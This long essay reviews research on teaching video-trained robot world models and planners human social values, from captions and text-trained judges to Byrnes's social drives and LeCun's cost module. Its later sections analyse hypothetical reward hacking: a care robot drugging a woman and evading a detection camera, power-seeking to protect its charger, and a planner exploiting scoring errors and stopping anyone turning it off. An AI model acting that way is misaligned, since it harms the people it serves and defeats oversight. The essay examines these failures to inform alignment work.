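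In *Video PreTraining* (2022), the human prior mainly helped a Minecraft agent find rewards. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. One that first learned to imitate human players, and was then trained further by reward, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. Without a penalty for drifting from the imitated behavior, progress stalled. Once an agent can find the rewards unaided, the task gives it no further reason to act like a person. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that found diamonds with no human data, though with simplified controls for breaking blocks.

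Robots will probably depend on human examples for longer than game agents do, because they can't safely fail millions of times in someone's kitchen. Hafner and colleagues give this risk as a reason to train on recordings. But their agent also shows a way around the problem, because it practised inside a world model. If world models become accurate enough to simulate kitchens, robots could practise in simulation for as long as developers like and drift further from the people they first copied.

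The loss may be hard to notice. Always passing the knife blade-first adds log(1/0.03), or about 3.5, to the divergence at a single decision. Averaged over the 24,000 actions a Minecraft agent takes in 20 minutes, that is 0.00015 per action, so an engineer watching the average would see a policy that still behaves almost exactly like a person.

### Outside the demonstrated range

The prior can also fail when no reward conflicts with it. Zhou and colleagues compared SWAM with other models trained on the same tidy simulated scenes. One of them, Fast-WAM, succeeded in 77.76% of trials in those scenes but only 1.92% after the lighting, clutter, background, camera position and table height changed. π0.5's success rate fell less, from 70.66% to 46.00%. These scores measure skill rather than polite behavior, but if a robot learned both from the same recordings, there is no obvious reason to expect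 the polite behavior to persist when the skills fail.

VIPER had a similar problem with the game Pong. Its video model was trained only on videos where the scoreboard showed zero for the opponent, so agents tended to become erratic when the opponent scored even once. Hiding the scoreboard during training made them more stable.

A penalty for leaving human behaviour doesn't solve this, because in an unfamiliar situation it only holds the robot close to the clone's guess.

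More varied training does widen the range of conditions a robot can handle. In the changed simulated scenes, SWAM's success rate rose from 34.56% without its extra pretraining to 53.84% after 20,000 steps on human recordings, and to 61.52% after longer training that included robot data. But the changes were to lighting, clutter and furniture, and none of them added a child to the scene.

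## Adding text through captions and language conditioning

Developers could try to make up for what video lacks by adding language. A short sentence such as "Never hand a knife to a small child" covers a case that thousands of hours of kitchen footage may miss. Most large video models already learn from some text, usually captions. Whether the text helps with values depends on what it is about and how training uses it.

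### A caption and a complaint

For their robot model SWAM, Zhou and colleagues had language models describe video clips at several levels of detail. In one clip, a hand picks up a packet of snacks. The last two rows of this table are invented examples of what someone in the room might have said.

| Kind of text | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brief caption | Pick up the snack. | The action and the object |
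| Medium caption | Pick up the snack in the light-blue package. | What the object looks like |
| Detailed caption | The right hand touches, grasps and lifts the packet, and the left hand does nothing. | Which hand moves, and in what order |
| Blame | That was Priya's, and she'd asked you to leave it. | Who owns the snack, what she asked for, and that the taker should have listened |
| Advice | If you're hungry, ask her. She'd probably give you half. | What to do instead |

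Anyone could check the captions against the picture, but the picture wouldn't show that Priya had asked for her snack to be left alone. Longer captions mostly add more visible detail. Some captions contain judgements, but these are often about appearance. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs: "A very cute small bird perched on a branch." Captions are also short. In VATEX, a video collection that Zhu, Han and colleagues used in *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) to compare video and language models, a typical caption for a ten-second clip has about 15 words.

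### Matching clips to captions

One way to use captions is to train two encoders together, as OpenAI did for images with CLIP in 2021. The same method works for video clips:

1. One encoder turns each picture or clip into a list of numbers, and the other turns each caption into a list of the same length.
2. A program takes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity s between every picture and every caption.
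3. Training adjusts both encoders so that each picture is more similar to its own caption than to the others.

For a picture v_i with caption c_i, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(v_i, c_i)/T) / Σ_j exp(s(v_i, c_j)/T) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and T sets how much small differences in similarity count. A matching loss does the same for each caption.

This teaches concepts because pictures that people describe with the same words end up with similar representations. But the encoders only have to learn enough to pick out the right caption. Picking one caption from a batch of 32,768 takes 15 bits of information, which the objects, the place and the action usually supply. Whether Priya had agreed would matter only if the batch also contained a nearly identical clip in which she had agreed.

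Vision models may not need captions to learn visual concepts. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of model on the same 2 billion web images: CLIP, with captions, and Web-DINO, without them. They then froze each vision model, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about images. Among models with 2 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% and Web-DINO 50.8%. With 5 billion parameters or more, Web-DINO could beat CLIP. The largest Web-DINO, trained on 8 billion examples, scored 55.2%, about the same as SigLIP, which was trained with captions on more than five times as many examples.

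Web-DINO still saw some text, because about half of its web images contained writing. When Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, compared with 36.1% for CLIP. The system also relied on Llama, a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, to produce the answers. If such a system can explain why someone in a photograph looks ashamed, the vision model may have detected only the lowered head and red face, while Llama connected them to shame.

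So developers can probably do without captions for objects, but the evidence is more mixed for social concepts. In the odd-one-out comparison of social scenes, CLIP matched people's judgements better than the video models trained without text did, but other comparisons of image models found no clear benefit from captions.

### Generating video from a prompt

In a video generator, the caption is a hint about what the clip should look like:

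1. A text encoder turns the caption into a series of codes.
2. The network that removes noise from the clip uses these codes through *cross-attention*, a mechanism that lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it.
3. Training changes the network to reduce its error on the clip, including by making better use of the words.

A word therefore matters only if it helps predict how the clip looks. "Gently" helps because gentle hands move slowly, but "without permission" hardly helps because people usually pick up a stolen snack the same way they pick up their own.

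In a world action model such as SWAM, the prompt can also affect what the robot does. SWAM's video part receives the words, and its action part uses what the video part computes. If someone first captioned the training footage to distinguish considerate handovers from careless ones, an operator could add "considerately" to every prompt, and the robot might copy the considerate people. This is the closest that captions come to supplying a disposition.

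Zhou and colleagues tested how much the wording of captions matters for skill. They trained versions of SWAM for 20,000 steps on the same human videos and gripper demonstrations, changing only the captions, and then trained each version further on the same 50 simulated tasks. These are the success rates in scenes with unfamiliar lighting, clutter and backgrounds:

| Captions for each segment of a recording | Success rate |
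|---|---|
| Brief | 47.20% |
| Medium | 49.60% |
| Detailed | 53.52% |
| Detailed, with a description of the surroundings | 55.04% |
| Detailed, but shuffled among the segments of the same recording | 52.00% |

Richer captions improved results by almost eight points. Attaching them to the right moment changed results by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with 1,250 trials per version.

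Much of the benefit of detailed descriptions may come from their varied wording. In a sample of the robot data, 145,430 recordings shared 592 instructions. When the researchers wrote 100 paraphrases of each instruction, which added no information about the recordings, the success rate rose from 50.80% to 54.76%. Detailed descriptions of each recording raised it to 56.16%, so paraphrasing alone achieved about three-quarters of the gain. Anyone who adds captions about right and wrong would have to check that the robot learns from their content and not just from their varied wording.

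### Training one network on text and video

A network can also learn from ordinary writing alongside video. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study by Meta and New York University, trained such networks from scratch. Most systems that handle both text and images start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the later training contributed. Their method works as follows:

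1. Cut text into tokens, and turn each image or video frame into codes.
2. Put both into one sequence and pass it through shared attention layers, so that the network can use earlier words to predict a picture and earlier pictures to predict a word.
3. For text, predict the next token. For images, predict the direction from noise to the clean codes.
4. Add the two losses, with the image loss counting three times as much:

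L = L_text + 3 L_image

Web text brings in much more than captions do. The main comparison used 520 billion tokens of it, which would include plenty of complaints, apologies and advice. Some networks trained on this text alone, and others also trained on 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture.

Uncaptioned video did not interfere with language learning. The network trained on text and video predicted new web text slightly better than the one trained on text alone, though all the mixtures did slightly worse on a collection of notes that was less like the training text. Captioned images harmed language learning the most, and the researchers suspect this was due more to the captions than to the pictures. On a measure where zero means the same average content, the distance from web text was 0.196 for ordinary web captions and 0.286 for machine-written ones. This is consistent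 with captions lacking much of what people usually write about, although the measure doesn't isolate values.

Language also influenced the training on uncaptioned video, because by default the network received each frame through SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with captions. However, the researchers found that training on raw pixels did not harm text prediction either.

Such a network can use knowledge from text when it generates images. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images it generated. But the study tested text prediction, questions about images, image generation and navigation, so it doesn't show whether a norm learned from text changes what the network predicts about people on video. In a larger version, a router sent each token to a few of 256 small sub-networks. Most of these specialised in text, and the ones that handled both text and images were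 more common in later layers. Norms learned from text could therefore end up in parts of the network that are rarely used for video.

The navigation test shows why even a network with all three parts of the prior might not act on them. The researchers used their network as a world model for a planner that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, chose movements by matching a goal picture. If the shortest route went through someone's bedroom, what the network had learned about privacy would affect the planner's choice only if it changed the final picture.

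Text may also make up a smaller share of larger models' training data. ThePrint's *Meta, NYU study finds video, not text, is better at teaching AI* (2026) reports the researchers' calculation that a model with a trillion parameters needs 51 times as much visual data relative to text as one with a billion. If the smaller model used equal amounts of text and visual data, text would make up only 2% of the larger one's data. Routing tokens to sub-networks reduces this imbalance, and 2% of such a large dataset could still be a lot of text.

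### Using a text-trained judge

Language can also enter through the reward, without the video model reading anything new. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, used this approach to improve a robot world model:

1. They collected 10,000 pairs of instructions and videos, including damaged and computer-generated videos, with six scores for each.
2. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles language and images, to predict these scores. This is the judge.
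3. They trained a much smaller network to copy the judge's scores, because the judge was too slow to use during reinforcement learning. The copy can score about 50 videos a second.
4. The world model generated groups of videos, and training made the ones that scored above their group's average more likely.

The judge can give up to ten points:

| What it scores | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Whether the robot follows the instruction | 3 |
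| Whether it handles the object successfully | 2 |
| Whether the video obeys physics | 2 |
| Whether the outcome fits the robot's actions | 1 |
| Whether the video is consistent over time | 1 |
| Whether contact between objects looks real | 1 |

After training, the world model averaged 8.52 points, compared with 7.74 for the next best model. The researchers' own judge produced these scores, but a different model and a small blinded study with people largely supported the ranking.

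Qwen's training text contains a lot about theft, injury and consent, but these six scores can convey almost none of it. A realistic video of a robot obeying an order to take Priya's snack could earn all ten points.

Adding a score for harm to this reward could make the world model it trains less accurate. The model is supposed to predict what will happen, but if it lost points whenever someone in its videos got hurt, it could learn to predict that nobody gets hurt, and a planner that relied on it would take more risks. The existing score for success could also lead it to predict success too often. That doesn't seem to have happened in the published tests, where its predictions also came closer to real footage than those of other models. A penalty for harm makes more sense in the planner's objective or the policy's reward, where it can change the robot's behavior without distorting the world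 model's predictions.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Vision models might not need this added text to learn concepts if they eventually learned the same ones as language models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations become more alike, whether they train on text, images or sound, because all these data come from the same world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

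To test this, researchers take a set of images with captions. For each one, they find the k most similar images according to a vision model and the k most similar captions according to a language model, and compute

score = (number of items in both lists) / k

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, and reported a score of 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01.

Researchers later found more signs of agreement. Fan and colleagues showed that Web-DINO's representations became more like Llama's as it trained on more images. Zhu and colleagues extended the test to video and found that VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without text, scored higher than the best image models. Giving the models more frames and all ten captions of each video raised some scores to almost 0.4 without further training.

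Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the test is too easy. Among only 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may just be another car, so both models choose it. When the researchers searched 15 million images, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many images, a vision model might pick a car seen from the same angle, while a language model might pick the same make from any angle. The score held steady only when k grew with the collection, so the models seem to agree on broad categories and disagree within them. Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further agreement, and a smaller test with VideoMAEv2 showed the same pattern.

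*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate position. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it finds that larger models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were also so large that they captured only broad categories.

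Gideoni and colleagues tested relations between concepts, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked 15,455 analogies. Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. If a linear translation T from text to vision existed, it would have to preserve every analogy:

v_A − v_B = v_C − v_D implies T(v_A) − T(v_B) = T(v_C) − T(v_D)

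Many analogies hold in text but not in vision, so no exact translation of this kind can exist. The researchers think abstract concepts are hard to capture in pictures, and they don't expect larger models to solve the problem.

The critics have the better evidence, and the differences they found between the models matter for values. In video, the closest match to someone stealing a bicycle is probably someone wheeling away their own bicycle, while in text it may be someone stealing a phone. Both models could therefore have a category for people with bicycles, but only the language model might have one for theft.

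Even complete convergence would not determine a model's dispositions, because two planners with identical world models can still have opposite rewards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes a milder case, in which language models can represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. The paper compares them to mammals, which have similar early visual systems but behave differently.

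### Written rules for robots

Developers can also add norms after training by putting written rules in the prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. To generate rules, they started with photographs of homes and offices and had a model suggest dangerous changes, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the changes, and the model then wrote rules to prevent the likely accidents. One rule requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". The program could also look for cases where a rule would do harm and amend the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human, which could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery.

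The researchers tested the rules on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. In a second version, they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its rules strictly. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements. Guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Good and bad reversed |
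|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With a normal prompt, even the longest rules added only four points, presumably because Gemini already knew most of the norms. The rules helped far more when the prompt reversed good and bad. Specific rules leave less to the reader's values. For example, a kind reader and a cruel one would interpret "do not leave the fenced area" the same way. Comparing results with and without rules somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because without rules the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule.

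A model still has to understand the rules it is given. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. An agent trained on little text would do much worse, since it would not understand what "consent" means. Google DeepMind's newer robot models don't have this problem because they are built on language models. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which reasons about scenes, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which controls movement, is based on Gemma.

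A developer could instead let a text-trained model check a text-light robot. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that blocks instructions that break the rules. In a small test with seven dangerous driving situations, several versions caught every harmful command. But those commands were in words, whereas a text-light policy outputs only motor signals, so the checker would have to judge a video of what the robot was about to do, perhaps generated by a world model.

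Models have been worse at recognising physical danger in video than in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on scenarios based on hospital injury reports. Given a written description, the three best models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On video, accuracy at recognising risks was 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Models also broke written rules about a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift, in at least 38.6% of cases. Newer models may do better, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports progress at recognising risks. It also describes separate collision-avoidance systems, which can stop a robot's arm from hitting someone without having to interpret any rule.

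### How much text, and what kind

Developers seem to need little or no text to teach a robot about objects and movement. Teaching norms probably takes much more, but the evidence leaves a huge range for how much. Frank estimates that a child hears at most about 48 million words by age four, while Tong and colleagues used about 10,000 times as many tokens. People also correct children, so a robot that only reads and watches would probably need more words than a child.

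The kind of text matters as much as the amount. If V-JEPA 2.1's 1.7 million hours of video had a 15-word caption for every ten seconds, the captions would total about 9 billion words and might still include nothing about who owned what. Adding one sentence like the complaint about Priya's snack to every hundredth caption would take only about 60 million words. The most useful sentences would give reasons and accompany pairs of clips that look alike but should be judged differently, such as one where Priya had agreed and one where she hadn't. Language models could write these sentences cheaply, but the robot would then learn a language model's judgments, and the model would need information that isn't in the video.

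Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs late in training, when their models had already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens. The amount they added is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent trained on little text would need. Such an agent might not understand the documents at all.

A better test would train several copies of a world action model on the same video and robot data, with a vision encoder that had never used captions. Only the text would differ:

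- no text
- ordinary captions
- captions with added judgements and reasons
- the same captions, with the judgements shuffled among the clips
- an equal number of words of ordinary web text, unconnected to the clips

The copy with shuffled judgements would show whether any improvement comes from varied wording, as it may in SWAM. Repeating the experiment with 10 million, 100 million and a billion words would show how much text is enough.

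The tests would have to work without words so that every copy could take them. Researchers could compare each copy's prediction error when people in a queue protest at someone pushing in with its error when they smile. They could also test whether the robot keeps a knife away from a child-sized dummy, and whether it still does so after further training that rewards speed. If the judgements improved the predictions about the queue but the robot still gave the dummy the knife, the model would have learned a norm from the text without becoming disposed to act on it. If the robot kept the knife away at first but handed it over after the speed training, the model would have gained a disposition from the text, but one too weak to last through that training.

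## Writing social values into the reward

Young children show that an agent can acquire human values without text. A three-year-old who can't read may comfort a crying friend, protest when someone takes more than their share of biscuits, and try to hide having done the same. People also had norms long before anyone could write. A developer might therefore hope to give a robot whatever gives children their values.

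People talk to children all day, feed them, pick them up when they fall and correct them, all of which a network trained on silent video lacks. *Endogenous Alignment* says this correction starts at about the first birthday, when adults begin teaching children to say "please", not to hit, and to ask for things instead of screaming. The paper argues that rewards and punishments work because children are born with instincts that make them teachable.

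Developers can add speech to a robot's training data and correct the robot with rewards. Copying a child's inborn drives is much harder, since no one knows exactly what they are. How much a robot would lose without them depends on how much of a child's kindness comes from those drives rather than from upbringing.

### Babies and a new sign language

If babies prefer kind characters before they understand speech, some values may be inborn or easy to learn by watching. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the babies both characters, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

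ManyBabies, a group that repeats well-known infant studies in many laboratories at once, got a different result in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The study included 567 infants of about the same ages in 37 laboratories. Some saw a control version with an inanimate object in place of the climber. Among those who saw the climber, about 49% chose the helper, which is about the rate expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than the first study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

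The larger study is much better evidence about this test, but it doesn't show that kindness has no inborn basis, because inborn traits can appear late, as teeth do. The original result wouldn't have shown that the preference was inborn either, because a six-month-old has already had six months of being helped. A baby who likes helpers also may not be inclined to help others.

More direct evidence about language comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a sign language in the late 1970s, after new schools brought them together. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, compared adults who had learned an early form of it as children with younger signers who had learned a richer one. The adults used few signs for mental states, such as thinking or knowing. They also tended to fail a false-belief test similar to the one with the cup in the dishwasher,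 although it required very little language. Over the next two years, the adults whose language developed also got better at the test.

These adults had spent their whole lives watching and living among people, so the study is about as close as human evidence comes to showing what people learn from observation without much language. It suggests that a video model may have trouble with false beliefs, and so with deception and consent, however much footage it gets. But the study was small, and people who learn new signs also have new conversations, which may have helped as much as the signs did. The adults had also lacked signed language rather than text. The study didn't test whether they were less kind or honest than other people, so it is evidence only about their understanding of concepts.

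### Why people follow rules when nobody is watching

*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* presents Byrnes's view that kind dispositions come mainly from inborn drives. Pope and Belrose had credited parents and society with shaping children into kind adults, which Byrnes calls almost as absurd as crediting parents for their children's four-chambered hearts. Parents can ruin a child through starvation or isolation, but he thinks evolution deserves most of the credit when things go well.

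In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) describes *approval reward*, the drive he considers most important for following norms. Your brain produces a reward when someone you like is paying attention to you and seems pleased. It later does the same when you only imagine what that person would think. People saving for a car feel proud months before they can drive it, and people who return a lost wallet feel proud even if nobody finds out.

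Approval reward differs from the rewards that engineers normally use. If an engineer watches a robot and secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following rules. That would give it no reason to follow them unobserved. Because approval reward responds to what a person is thinking, rather than to what an observer sees, it can make a plan to cheat unpleasant before any cheating happens, even if the plan is sure to succeed.

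Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, places approval reward among four related drives:

| What the drive responds to | In someone you like | In someone you dislike |
|---|---|---|
| How they feel | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer |
| How they feel about you | Approval: it feels good when they are pleased with you | Provocation: it feels good to annoy them |

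Byrnes would leave the drive in the last column out of an AI. Even the other two drives could go badly wrong. An AI with only sympathy might keep everyone on a heroin drip, and one that cared only about admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. He hopes that pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes would restrain sympathy, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

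He also worries that honesty may depend on some risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out, and a very powerful AI might never have reason to picture that. On reflection, he thinks he mostly cares about being an honest person, since he minds the idea of getting caught even when the other person wouldn't be upset. He concludes that such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

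### Finding the right place in the network

Anyone programming these drives would face a labelling problem. According to Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), people learn nearly everything they know about the world after birth, and the brain stores this knowledge as a huge unlabelled structure. Some pattern of activity in that structure comes to represent being insulted. An inborn reaction to insults has to respond to that pattern, but the genes can't specify in advance where it will be. Byrnes proposes that simple inborn detectors help solve this problem, for example by drawing attention to faces.

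An engineer with a trained video model has much the same problem. Byrnes's tentative plan has these steps:

1. Let the AI watch a great deal of video, so that it forms concepts of human emotions in order to predict what people do.
2. Find those concepts inside the network and label them.
3. Make the AI pay attention to people, using detectors for things like faces and speech.
4. Give it a reward or a penalty when a labelled emotion is active while it is thinking about someone.

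Byrnes thinks an AI could develop sympathy in this way by watching YouTube, but not approval, which requires live people who react to what the AI does. The people in V-JEPA's footage don't react to what it does.

The detectors also determine whom the AI cares about. The AI may care as little about some people as most of us care about bacteria if the detectors are too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they are too broad.

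Byrnes guesses that the drives related to compassion would fill hundreds of lines of rough code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. He works full time on finding them and has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into a learning part and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learning part's goals. The specific circuit he proposes for social drives is still a hypothesis. It fits a lot of everyday experience, but he developed it with that experience in mind, so the fit is weak evidence that it is correct.

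### Could a good upbringing be enough?

Scott Viteri takes the opposite side in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that what a capable AI learns from will matter more than how engineers build it. Successful networks tend to learn the same concepts. Image models, for instance, keep developing curve detectors. Viteri expects values to converge too, since they are built out of concepts.

Viteri asks us to imagine octopuses that invent the kind of network behind today's language models. They would need computers, chip factories and worldwide supply chains, so they must have learned to cooperate on an enormous scale. He expects them to have reasonably human values by then. He thinks alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

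Even if this is right, the good values may come too late. Viteri himself expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and later to regret killing people in its teenage years.

Byrnes objected in the comments that an upbringing works only on something built to respond to it. Suppose a chess program is put in a loving home, where it finds a chess set and plays against itself for ten years. It would not have had anything like a childhood, even though its surroundings were the same as a child's. Most children play with other children because they want to, and that desire comes from inside them.

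Viteri replied that an AI would learn to play because playing helps it predict its companions, and that it would also act in ways that made its surroundings more predictable. Byrnes answered that breaking its own sensors would achieve that more easily, and that ordinary predictors don't choose outputs to make later data easier to predict. He imagined training a network on strings in which A is followed 99.9% of the time by B and ten random letters, and otherwise by a long run of Cs. Writing C after A would make the rest of the string easy to predict, but the network would still give B a probability of 99.9%. Similarly, a predictor trained on video of family life would learn to say "I'm hungry" when a person in its place would, regardless of its own battery level.

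Viteri accepts that programmers have to build something in, but he thinks they need to build in only a little. This is more plausible for language models than for planners trained on video. A language model learns to reproduce what people's social drives led them to write, but a planner has to get its motives from its objective.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes another way to avoid special code. If simulating other people creates a weak wish to give them what they want, an AI that got better at predicting people would also become somewhat kinder. Con artists seem to contradict this, because they simulate their victims very well, though their greed might outweigh the weak wish. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC lacks even the weak wish, because the simulated person is part of its world model and only its objective scores the results.

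### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes to build drives into a machine directly. The plan combines a world model of the V-JEPA kind with a *cost module*, which outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. The planner tries to keep that number low. For a state of the world s, it is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers write and learning can't change. It is a weighted sum of terms, such as one for overheating and one for a low battery. TC is the *critic*, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. To choose what to do, the agent predicts the states a sequence of actions would lead to, adds up their cost, and adjusts the sequence until the total stops falling.

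The critic matters because the planner can look only so far ahead. If a pan will catch fire in ten minutes and the plan covers two, the intrinsic cost of every predicted state may be low. A critic that has learned from the agent's memory that smoke tends to come before damage will raise the cost of leaving the pan on the stove. Training lowers

(IC(later state) − TC(earlier state))²

averaged over remembered pairs of states.

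LeCun suggests many terms for the intrinsic cost. Some cover the robot's own "pain", "hunger" and curiosity, and others would raise the cost of going near a fire or wielding dangerous tools. The social terms would make it rewarding to be with people, receive their praise and perceive their joy, and unpleasant to perceive their pain. LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Sensors can measure heat and battery charge, but LeCun describes the social terms in only a few phrases and gives no method for computing them.

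In later talks, LeCun puts more emphasis on *guardrails*, which are conditions that every plan must satisfy. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to be safe by construction, and compares the work to making aeroplanes safe. In symbols, the planner would

minimise the cost of the task, subject to g(s) ≤ 0 in every predicted state

where g is above zero when a state breaks the guardrail. This is stricter than adding a term to the cost. If swinging an arm fast past someone's head saves 8 points of time and costs 5 points of danger, a planner that adds the two will swing the arm. With a guardrail on speed near people, it has to reject that plan however much time it would save.

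Guardrails also apply in situations that nobody has filmed. A limit on force could protect a toddler pulling on the robot's charging cable, even if no demonstration includes a toddler. But engineers have to be able to compute g, which they can do for force and distance. A guardrail against humiliating someone would need a reliable detector of humiliation.

### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) agrees that an agent with this design might be kind, but argues that no one knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to make it kind.

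Byrnes starts with the reward terms that have nothing to do with people. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure no one can keep it from its charger, and a curious agent has a reason to make sure no one can confine it to dull work. Removing these terms wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent probably needs curiosity to learn, and almost any other goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is also easier to achieve with more power and resources. LeCun has often argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't require one, since an agent that only wants to stay charged can still find control useful.

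The social terms would have to outweigh these motives. Because LeCun doesn't explain how to compute them, Byrnes guesses at a method:

1. Record what the robot's camera and microphone pick up while it moves around at random.
2. Pay people to rate each moment from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain.
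3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot.
4. Train a network to predict the score from new video, freeze it, and put it into the intrinsic cost.

The robot could get a perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them so much heroin that they thank it all day. It would be interacting with joyful people who praise it, and none of them would be in pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it definitely would. He knows that heroin would feel good and still doesn't seek it out, and a robot's critic might likewise never learn to favour such a plan.

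### From "make Ruth happy" to a probability

An instruction to make someone happy can become dangerous without any mistake in the ratings. Suppose a care robot gets one point if a woman called Ruth is happy at the end of the day, and none if she isn't. If a plan gives her a probability p of being happy, its average reward is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

The planner picks the plan with the highest average, so it maximises the probability that Ruth is happy. This maximising follows from using a planner, even though no one asked for it. Byrnes calls algorithms of this type "ruthless-ifiers" in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

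Suppose that cooking Ruth's favourite meal has an 80% chance of success, inviting her sister has a 90% chance, and slipping a drug into her tea has a 99% chance. A human carer would settle for inviting the sister, but the planner chooses the drug because it compares only the chances of success.

Developers could take away a point whenever a camera detects that the robot has drugged someone. If the camera detects this 5% of the time, the drug still scores 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, and the robot still uses it. A ten-point penalty lowers the score to 0.49, which makes the sister's visit the better plan. But the penalty also gives the robot a reason to avoid the camera, and if it reduces the chance of detection below 0.9%, drugging Ruth becomes the best plan again.

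A guardrail against any state in which Ruth has been drugged would work better, if the world model represents what is in her tea. But the robot might then hide her post in case it contains bad news, or stop her from phoning a friend who upsets her. Someone would have to anticipate each of these behaviours and add another guardrail against it.

### Rewards that predict feelings

A better model of people's feelings might make some of these guardrails unnecessary. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader suggested training a network on video with realistic body language, then asking it how good or bad a person would feel in any situation. Byrnes pointed out that a pure video predictor can only predict more video, not answer questions. Another reader proposed training a probe on the predictor's codes, using a modest number of clips labelled with people's feelings, much as Garcia and Isik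 did to estimate how positive a scene looks. Byrnes agreed that developers would do something like this, but said the hard problem is a different one.

The hard problem is that a planner searching for high scores can find plans that score highly because the network is wrong about them. Byrnes imagines a robot that discovers that films of happy people raise its score. It starts editing the films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score even more. It then plays the result on a loop and has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off.

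A small calculation shows how a longer search can make this worse. Suppose the real benefit of ordinary plans follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the network's score adds a random error with the same standard deviation. One plan in a thousand, like the film, helps nobody but scores ten points. The planner picks the highest-scoring plan it finds.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is like the film | Average real benefit of the chosen plan |
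|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | Almost none |

More searching helps at first, because the ordinary errors only reduce the benefit. After that, it mostly helps the planner find the film. A developer who tested the robot with short searches would see it improve and might reasonably decide to give it a faster computer.

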